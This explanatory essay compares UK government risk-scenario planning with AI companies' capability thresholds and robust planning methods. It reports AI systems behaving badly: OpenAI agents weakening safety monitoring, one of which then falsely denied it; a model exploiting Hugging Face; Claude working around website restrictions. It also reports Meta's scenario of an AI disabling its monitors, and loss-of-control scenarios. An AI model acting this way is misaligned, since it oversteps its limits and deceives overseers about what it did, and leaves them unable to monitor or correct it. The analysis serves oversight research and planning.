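South Korea is the usual example given in favour of planning for specific scenarios. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East, and it spread through hospitals, killing 38 people. The country then changed its rules to let officials approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, and gave contact tracers access to records such as phone locations. It approved its first commercial COVID-19 test in early February 2020. South Korea recorded about 900 COVID-19 deaths that year, while Britain, with a population about 30 per cent larger, recorded more than 70,000.

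Preparing for one specific, recent outbreak seems to have worked very well in South Korea. But other differences between the countries, including border controls and the early use of masks, also affected the death tolls, so comparing the tolls does not isolate the effect of the plans. South Korea was also fortunate that the next pandemic came from another coronavirus.

Britain had also learned from recent outbreaks. It wrote its 2011 strategy soon after swine flu, which officially killed 457 people there, and based its scenario for emerging diseases on SARS. But British officials used SARS mainly to estimate the number of deaths. South Korea had seen its hospitals spread MERS because it could not find infected people fast enough, so it built a testing system to find them. That system would have been useful against many infections, including some that look nothing like MERS, whereas Britain's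 estimate of 200 deaths was useful only if the next disease behaved like SARS.

The hospital official could apply this to the IT outage of July 2024 by asking which tasks failed first in each hospital and fixing those, without assuming that the next outage will have the same cause or last as long.

### What the government has changed

In her third recommendation, Hallett says the British governments should stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She says they should consider prevention as well as response, analyse how emergencies combine, and take account of long-term risks, vulnerable people and what the country can actually do.

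Officials have broadened the pandemic scenario. The 2022 assessment already had more generic disease scenarios, and the 2026 guide covers "Disease X", the World Health Organization's term for an unknown pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The guide gives it a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years and the highest impact score. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the old scenario relied on influenza. It reports that planning now covers all five routes of transmission, which should include water and insect bites. The government has also held its largest ever national pandemic exercise.

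The new scenario no longer specifies influenza, but officials have apparently kept the old assumptions about how many people a pandemic will infect and kill. The version on the Cabinet Office's register website is a respiratory pandemic in which 2.5 per cent of patients die, and the 2026 guide assumes that up to half the population falls ill. In the 2019 influenza scenario, 820,000 of 32.8 million patients died, also 2.5 per cent. SARS killed about 10 per cent of patients. An equally deadly virus that infected 32.8 million people would kill about 3.3 million.

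The government also still writes one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, a practice Hallett wanted it to move away from. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessment until 2020, told the inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. Her objection has some merit, since three scenarios for each of the 87 standalone risks would mean 261 assessments, each with its own scores and expert review. Officials could limit the work by adding scenarios only where a different version of the event would need different equipment, laws or staff. That would clearly include pandemics but might exclude heavy snowfall.

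The academy's review proposed a range of scenarios for every risk and less emphasis on likelihood. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the inquiry something similar, reasoning that a very unlikely event still has huge effects if it happens. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, found a bias against unlikely, high-impact risks and said that the scores could create false confidence. It noted that the 2017 public register had projected up to 100 deaths from an emerging disease. The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting separate risks and to build "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with many kinds of shock.

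When money is short, it is sensible to set priorities by weighing likelihood against severity. A planner who ignored likelihood could spend as much on preparing for an asteroid strike as on preparing for flooding. The critics have a stronger case about how officials use the estimates. Officials who doubt a probability estimate have good reason not to buy expensive equipment that would help only in that catastrophe, but they should still keep the catastrophe on the list.

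Progress on combined emergencies is also limited. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (16 November 2026) concludes that current plans deal with a power cut or a cyberattack but not with several emergencies at once. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists the committee's main proposals, including a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and regular stress tests across industries. Hallett had wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each emergency, at least for emergencies that affect the whole country. The government still uses that system, but it has strengthened the Cabinet Office's role in the largest emergencies and begun a separate National Capabilities Assessment of what the country can do in a crisis.

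### Where AI fits

The register has no separate entry for a disaster caused by AI. The UK Government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk and covers it in a different document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which it describes as its first dedicated assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The analysis came out on 8 July 2025 and covers 26 risks, including climate change and antibiotic resistance.

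The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not score likelihood. It explains that the usual probability-based method does not suit lasting problems that affect many systems at once. The Government Office for Science, which also wrote *AI Scenarios 2030*, developed an alternative with the Cabinet Office. For each risk, they describe the current evidence, possible futures and links to other risks.

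The document also shows organisations how to write their own scenarios. A group picks several chronic risks, writes short stories about how they could combine, and keeps the most challenging one. The worked example is close to the hospital official's problem. In it, AI-designed ransomware becomes more common and firms try to hire more cyber specialists, but there are not enough of them. The group traces the consequences over one year, two to three years, three to five years, and five to 20 years, then chooses three actions to begin with.

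This approach combines a fairly specific starting point with a horizon long enough to justify slow measures, such as training specialists. Scoring the risk of a cyberattack over two years gives nobody a reason to start such measures. However, no one has to act on the result. The analysis warns that the measures it lists may not be current government policy, and the government plans to publish a new edition sometime before the end of this Parliament.

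The register also covers AI through its effects on other risks. The department responsible for each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI could make that risk worse. According to the UK Government's guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and allow less skilled people to take part.

Loss of control over an AI system is covered in a third register. Dan Jarvis told Parliament in his answer of 25 February 2026 that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, and a minister from that department added in March that many experts take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. So the government has written loss-of-control scenarios but has not put one in the register that hospitals, councils and businesses use.

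There are good arguments for this arrangement. AI can contribute to fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats, so a single "AI disaster" entry would be as unhelpful as a single entry for terrorism. Planners can prepare for a laboratory outage without settling its cause. Estimating the probability of an "AI disaster" would also be very difficult. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical routes to a loss of control, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain.

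The register's rules also suit AI risk poorly. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, there would be no human attacker whose intent the intelligence services could assess, and no record of similar disasters from which to calculate a rate. Under the 2019 guidance, risks with too little evidence went on a list for later review.

However, the government has found ways round such problems before. It gives Disease X a likelihood score even though the disease is by definition unknown, though officials can at least count past pandemics. The 2019 assessment also included chronic risks, for which departments described the worst case as an increase in the problem over a set period, such as a rise in human trafficking. The government could do the same for AI, for instance by describing a year in which successful attacks on hospitals tripled.

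A more serious objection is that a chronic problem can produce a sudden emergency. Berry (2026) made this case in April with three other MPs, in a letter about Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies, which the government classes as a chronic risk. The MPs argue that a foreign government could cut off a service overnight, and that this would need a different remedy from a normal cyberattack because the backup could not use technology from the same country. If the hospital official's main and backup systems both come from American companies, the backup protects her against a software fault but not against American sanctions.

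Berry and her colleagues were writing about foreign governments, but the same reasoning applies to a loss of control. If the hospitals' defences relied on the AI model that had gone wrong, staff would have to switch off their protection during the attack. Somebody would also need the authority to order a company to shut the model down. A plan for a ten-day laboratory outage covers neither problem. A loss of control therefore seems to meet the register's test for a new entry, which is whether its consequences differ from those of existing entries.

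Officials have also warned about losing control of AI. A peer quoted in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* debate cited the head of MI5 on AI systems that may evade human control, and the government's AI Security Institute on a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. These warnings make it harder to explain why the emergency planners who would have to respond have no shared scenario for such an event, even though the warnings don't show that it is likely within five years.

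Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to judge. The MPs complain that the government has published only a summary of its work on chronic technology risks, with little indication of which remedies it has considered or whether they would work. They contrast this with France, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, which have openly debated their dependence on foreign technology. The Dutch government published a policy paper on its digital autonomy in December 2025, and some German emergency authorities are installing open-source office software as a backup.

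The Netherlands also has a standing network of research institutes write and score scenarios for the government, whereas British departments score the risks they are responsible for. Outside authors have less reason to play down a problem that a department has neglected. They might still have made the British mistake over COVID-19, because experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat. Publishing the scenarios gives people outside that consensus a chance to object.

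A public entry for loss of control could describe a scenario in which a widely used AI model has begun to act against its operators' instructions, organisations may have to stop using it within hours, and a safe replacement could take weeks. The entry would not need a date, a company or an explanation of the model's behaviour. Hospitals could then find out which of their systems depend on a single model, and they can do that now, regardless of the scenario's probability.

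## How AI companies turn threat scenarios into capability thresholds

AI companies write scenarios about harm that people could do with their models, or that the models could do themselves. They use these scenarios to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, set one for models that can attack well-defended computer systems without human help. In August 2026, it paused some of its work because a new model might have reached that level.

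A capability threshold needs a fairly detailed account of how a harm would happen, but no date. This seems to avoid the trade-off between how detailed a scenario is and how far ahead it is set. The companies have still had to make forecasts, because safeguards can take months to build.

### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* summarizes the company's threat scenarios, so readers can follow most of the reasoning. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, then works out which scenarios could lead to it, which abilities a model would need in each, and how to test for those abilities. One of its cyber scenarios resembles the hospital official's problem.

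| Step | Meta's example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI makes it much easier or cheaper to mount a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Threat scenario | A model substantially helps attackers break into an organisation with typical security, perhaps to demand a ransom, for much less money or time than they would need without advanced AI |
| Abilities needed | Running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms, sending convincing personalised phishing messages on a massive scale, writing malware that evades common detectors, and mapping networks much faster than a professional |
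| Threshold | "High", if releasing the model could substantially contribute to the scenario |
| Evaluation | Automated tests, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and studies of how much the model helps people, typically before Meta adds safety measures |
| Safeguard | Tighter control over access to the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and no release until Meta has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower |

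A higher threshold, "critical", applies if merely continuing to develop the model could contribute to a scenario. It also applies if releasing the model would enable an otherwise impossible scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk.

The scenario specifies the kind of target and a standard of comparison, but no attacker, date or named organisation. A tester can therefore build a mock network with ordinary security and see how far the model gets. The outcome is less clearly defined, because Meta doesn't publish a figure for "significant" losses or "large-scale" casualties. Laws in California and New York set thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ten days without laboratories at a dozen hospitals could fall above or below those thresholds.

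Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Someone must be able to describe and simulate a path to it, the harm must be catastrophic, nobody could cause it in the same way without general-purpose AI, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria make the scenarios testable, but they leave out harms that build up slowly, which Meta handles through other processes. Meta also acknowledges that it may not have anticipated every scenario.

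For loss of control, Meta concentrates on two safeguards, the ability to evaluate a model before release and the ability to monitor it in use. It reasons that many catastrophes could happen only after the same few safeguards had failed, so it doesn't try to list them. In one scenario, an AI system disables its monitors to pursue its own objectives. A tester can check for that without knowing what the system would do next. Describing the safeguard failure in detail seems sensible when nobody can foresee the final harm.

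Meta argues that outcomes will stay relevant for longer than any list of model abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly suggests that regulators set an acceptable level of risk and companies work out which capabilities would push risk above it. Regulators could then keep the same level for many years while companies revised their capability thresholds with each generation of models.

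### Replacing "when" with "if"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get such help from it. People who expect this ability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2047 can accept the same rule, and if the ability never arrives, the rule places little burden on developers.

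In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

A company that makes such a promise doesn't need to predict when the condition will be met, but it still needs time to build its safeguards. If early tests give less warning than a safeguard takes to build, the company must start building before those tests, pause, or carry on without protection.

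Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records how long one safeguards project took. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal system that could find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. It had "moderate confidence" of finishing by 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October, after about seven and a half months. This lead time suggests that a company should start some safeguards long before a model reaches the relevant capability threshold, though a single success is little evidence of how well Anthropic forecasts its own work.

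### How the companies' thresholds differ

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but the company was still applying it to new models in September 2026. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three companies.

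| Company and version | Cyber threshold | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | None | – |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025), "High" | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025), "Critical" | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |
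| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm the model would add |

A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, if it could automate attacks but few criminals were likely to use it.

Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds are more specific about the attacker. One covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to produce known kinds of weapon. The other, for novel weapons, applies if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Because the first threshold states the attacker's starting skill, testers know what kind of volunteers to recruit. Anthropic's threshold for models that automate research depends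 partly on whether AI progress has undergone "dramatic acceleration", which is much harder to test.

The companies also publish different amounts of evidence for their judgements. The section on misalignment (AI systems acting on unintended goals) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into eight claims that critics can challenge separately, including the claim that the threat modelling itself is sufficient. By contrast, the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 version gave no details of how OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies set thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often rely on private tests that outsiders can't check.

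They propose translating the cyber and biological thresholds into expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital systems, 1 per cent succeed, and each success does £5 million of damage. The expected harm is £50 million a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the expected harm rises to £150 million, an increase of £100 million. If restricting the model to vetted organisations prevented nine-tenths of that increase, the model would add only £10 million. OpenAI's wording would put the model at the same level whether it was released publicly or restricted, but a threshold based on expected harm might apply only to the public release.

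The calculation makes companies' decisions easier to compare, but its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 2 per cent could add between $2 billion and $20 billion a year. Their figures for attack volumes and success rates are illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. For AI research, they suggest measuring the pace of progress instead, because faster research could worsen many different risks.

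### Where forecasts return

A company that needs months to build a safeguard has to set its warning point below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would warn the company while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

The warning time depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it multiplies by *g* each year,

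months of warning = 12 × ln 6 ÷ ln *g*

Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with growth that rises from ninefold to 81-fold a year. The table applies both rates to the buffer. The second row assumes that the company tests its models only after each fourfold increase, an interval Anthropic adopted in 2024.

| When the model passes the warning level | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
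|---|---|---|
| On the day of a test | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Just after a test, so that the next test detects it | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

With the faster growth, even a perfectly timed test would have left Anthropic less than the seven and a half months it took to build the system. A buffer that was adequate when the company set it can become too small even if the policy stays the same.

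Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 the company had dropped the sixfold figure because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal while capabilities grew smoothly, though it said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The October 2024 update also turned another threshold, for models that can copy themselves and keep operating on their own, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it now led to more tests and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. Anthropic had described the original abilities before it understood the threat well, and it later decided that they did not justify those safeguards.

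The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires explicit forecasts. Companies that sign it must write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, with an appropriate amount of detail, and must allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to explain its assumptions. Regulators could later check whether a company's models tended to cross thresholds earlier than it had predicted. If they did, regulators would have a good reason to ask for a wider margin.

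### The end of an unconditional promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

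The main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for instance if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build one. This second condition depends on a forecast about rivals' secret work. It may seldom be met, since the leading American companies were at most two months apart when the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. Anthropic argues reasonably against promising to stop alone, but without that promise a regulator or a hospital is less able to predict what the company will do when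 a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic also made its safeguard requirements less specific. It had found fixed lists of security controls for future models "overly rigid", and now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This way, companies don't commit to measures that may be out of date by the time they need them. The drawback, as Anthropic admits, is that two companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

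### Cyber abilities that came early

Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI found in June that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A planner who had scheduled a defence by the trend would have been that late. The main attraction of an if-then rule is that a good test could have detected the jump whenever it came.

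Anthropic restricted the model even though its policy had no cyber threshold to trigger that decision. Anterola and colleagues note that an earlier version of the policy described a dangerous level of cyber ability but said the exact threshold and safeguards were unclear, and that the February rewrite dropped the category. A company can therefore respond well without a threshold, but outsiders had no rule for judging whether Anthropic should have acted sooner or done more.

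OpenAI did have a rule, which was to act when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. Acting before confirmation gained the company about three and a half weeks.

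However, not all the safeguards were ready. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the "Critical" level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. When it was published, the largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, as were many activities involving Astra until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

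Astra was one reason for the delay. The other was a security incident in which an OpenAI model exploited Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The company had recognised the dangerous capability, having rated earlier models "High" for cyber ability, but it misjudged where the harm might happen. It had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools.

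### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had more trouble defining when AI is speeding up AI research dangerously. It introduced a threshold for this in 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and rewrote it in February 2026. That month Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company wanted.

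Readers of the rewritten policy could not tell whether it meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The two can differ considerably, because twice as much research effort may produce less than twice as much progress. In July the company clarified how it would treat gains from AI that are offset by other factors. If AI tools double the pace of research but a chip shortage halves it, progress continues at its old speed and Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the policy is meant to detect the start of an accelerating loop.

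The current version of Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. It is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at double both the normal rate and the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and further acceleration is likely. Because expected progress counts, the second test is partly a forecast.

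Anthropic used that route in November. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company announced that it had met the threshold because of its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not because of what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

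Acting on an expectation gives a company more time to prepare, but outsiders cannot easily check the expectation. The best independent evidence is METR's assessment that month, in which it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The assessment covered well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, saying those details could help other developers speed up. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

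It is unclear how much the November decision requires Anthropic to do. Its policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. A decision based on future models may not make any current model "highly capable", so Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company without having to get a review. It could remove the doubt by having its next report reviewed externally, whichever models that report covers.

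### Harms below the thresholds

Most of the misbehaviour companies disclosed in 2026 was far less serious than the catastrophes in their frameworks. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents, according to Fortune. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

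Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that would irreversibly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, so an unwanted message to a government website falls far below it. The company can fairly reply that it wrote the policy for catastrophes and manages smaller harms by other means. But a small incident can reveal a weakness that could also lead to a serious one. An agent that ignores a restriction on a harmless website might also ignore one on the hospitals' software.

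OpenAI's 2025 framework update listed "Undermining Safeguards" among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company had foreseen this kind of behaviour but had not set a threshold for it. Writing more scenarios would not have fixed that, because the company lacked a test and an agreed response.

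METR found a related weakness when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had written in its policy that the case for safety might at first rely heavily on limited abilities. This argument is reasonable for a weak model but could fail for the next one, and Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities will change suddenly as models grow.

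These events show two different faults. The companies focused too narrowly when they left out some internal tests or had no measure for agents that interfere with monitoring. Anthropic's research threshold covered many kinds of harm, but it was so hard to define that nobody outside the company could tell when it had been crossed. OpenAI's detailed cyber threshold worked better, since it led the company to act within weeks, and it would probably have worked better still if OpenAI had prepared the safeguards in advance.

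OpenAI now says it needs to go beyond its current framework, which it plans to revise to cover training as well as release. Anthropic's approach is to publish regular risk reports and invite outside review instead of writing detailed rules that may soon be obsolete. Neither approach guarantees that safeguards will be ready in time.

### Slowing the models

If safeguards take too long, a company can develop its models more slowly instead. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would limit how fast AI could improve itself and would place independent evaluators inside companies. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian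 states build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can catch up. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, and that this delay could grow.

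If a new generation of models took three months to build, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15 per cent. That is long enough to run many tests. But if the tests showed that a model needed a safeguard that took seven months to build, Anthropic would have to wait much longer or use the model without the safeguard.

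## Planning from response capabilities and triggers

An AI company's if-then commitments cover only what the company will do. If a model escapes anyway, or criminals use one to shut down the hospitals' laboratories, government officials have to find out, decide what to do and act. Capability-based planning, which is well established in American defence, starts from those tasks. Planners list what a government might have to do in many different futures, check which of those things it can already do, and invest in the ones it would need most often or could least do without. The hospital official would ask how long a dozen hospitals could test urgent blood samples without their software, instead of how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

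### Expecting predictions to fail

In *Driving in the Dark*, Richard Danzig (2011), a former US Navy secretary, uses military purchasing to argue for this kind of planning. He accepts that planners will always predict, but thinks they should also plan on the assumption that their long-range predictions will be wrong. The Pentagon designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, then used them in Iraq, where it struggled to deliver enough fuel and insurgents buried bombs in the roads. He traces the Iraq war partly to a badly designed ballot paper in one Florida county, which probably decided the 2000 presidential election and which no defence planner could have forecast.

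Danzig thinks scenario sets are good practice but only help planners test strategies, not develop them. He recommends buying equipment faster while postponing decisions that can wait, building factories that can switch products, preferring adaptable equipment, building more equipment for short-term use, and keeping several competing designs.

Buying faster eases the trade-off between detail and distance, because a shorter lead time means a shorter forecast horizon. It would help the official in the same way as dividing her four-year measure into stages. Danzig's example is the mine-resistant vehicle. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths in Iraq between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008, and all the main types of bomb were apparent by 2005 at the latest. The Pentagon still took more than two years to act on a request for the vehicles, partly because military leaders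 hoped such wars would be brief.

His remedies cost money, and he admits that competing designs look wasteful. If the official split the hospitals between two software suppliers, she would lose a bulk discount every year in return for protection she might never use.

### Testing a plan against many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out robust decision making, a procedure for finding actions that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures.

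1. The people affected list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, the measures by which they would judge success, and the ways these might be connected.
2. A computer combines the answers into hundreds, thousands or even millions of possible futures.
3. The planners propose a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it does badly.
4. The planners change the strategy, often by letting it adapt to new information, and search again.
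5. They describe the futures in which the final strategy still fails, and decide whether to accept that risk.

The researchers tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy they tested failed in some plausible futures. Their final strategy sets environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusts policy each year to reach them, unless the cost is too high. It did well in most futures under four ways of judging success. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those. They offered the result as a demonstration of the method and made no policy recommendation.

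One way to compare strategies is by regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. The table applies this measure to the official's choice, with invented figures for the harm each option avoids.

| Future | Detection software now | Paper procedures only | Paper procedures now, software later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack in three years | 100 | 40 | 70 |
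| Faulty software update | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Flood | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Largest regret | 40 | 60 | 30 |

Although the staged plan is never the best option, it comes close in every future, so its largest regret is the smallest of the three. Adding one more future can reverse the official's decision, even though she uses no probabilities. Suppose the attack comes next year, before the staged plan has reached the software, and the three options avoid 100, 40 and 30 units. The staged plan's largest regret then rises to 70, and buying the software now becomes the most robust choice.

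Lempert and his co-authors would say, fairly, that finding such a row is the purpose of the search. But she still has to decide how seriously to take the row, and they accept that probabilities can be useful at that late stage, when only a few uncertainties matter. The futures also depend on who writes the software that generates them. Danzig quotes RAND researchers who acknowledged that no widely accepted standards existed for judging such software.

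### Deciding in stages

Dutch water planners face a similar problem over a horizon of decades. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for them and tries it on the Rhine delta. The planner sets a long-term vision, commits to some short-term actions, and establishes a framework for choosing later ones.

In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) explain that any action may eventually stop meeting its objective as conditions change. They call the point where this happens an adaptation tipping point. The planner draws the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, which shows where the plan has to switch to another action at each tipping point. She also chooses signals to watch so that she knows when to start the next action or reconsider the plan.

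Suppose paper procedures can cope as long as no more than 30 hospitals share the same software, because private laboratories can absorb that much extra work. Twelve hospitals share it today and six join each year, so the tipping point is three years away. Moving some of them to a second supplier takes two years, so the official must start in one year, and her trigger is the 18 hospitals that will share the software by then.

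She needs to know how fast hospitals are joining, but not when an attack will come or who will carry it out. If 12 join each year instead of six, the number will grow from 18 to 30 in one year, and the second supplier will arrive a year late. To have two years' warning at that rate, she would have had to start when six hospitals shared the software, and more than six already do.

The same difficulty arose with Anthropic's warning buffer, and it is probably worse for AI than for rivers. The Rhine study concluded only that the approach was worth using and testing further.

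### Resilience, slow or fast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give similar advice, based on their expectation that AI will change society gradually. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. They want policymakers to prefer measures that will still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

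Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from events that nobody has foreseen. They think governments can take three kinds of measures that would help whatever happens: strengthening institutions such as the free press, building up technical expertise and research, and developing practical defences such as early warning systems and incident reporting. A fourth kind, which includes encouraging competition and the release of open models, would help if AI is a normal technology, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these last measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

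They oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few organisations. If many services depend on one model, they share its weaknesses, just as Windows computers shared the weaknesses that let worms spread in the 2000s. But someone who expects superintelligence may want that restriction so that governments have fewer developers to watch. Looking for a robust policy cannot settle this disagreement, because the same measure helps in one future and does harm in the other.

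*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a direct reply, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". But it accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because such an unusual technology makes it more important to keep improving defences. *Radical Optionality*, also published by the legal research group LawAI, starts from a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years on the scale of the industrial revolution. It favours building the government's ability to respond to a broad range of scenarios, because nobody knows what such AI would be able to do.

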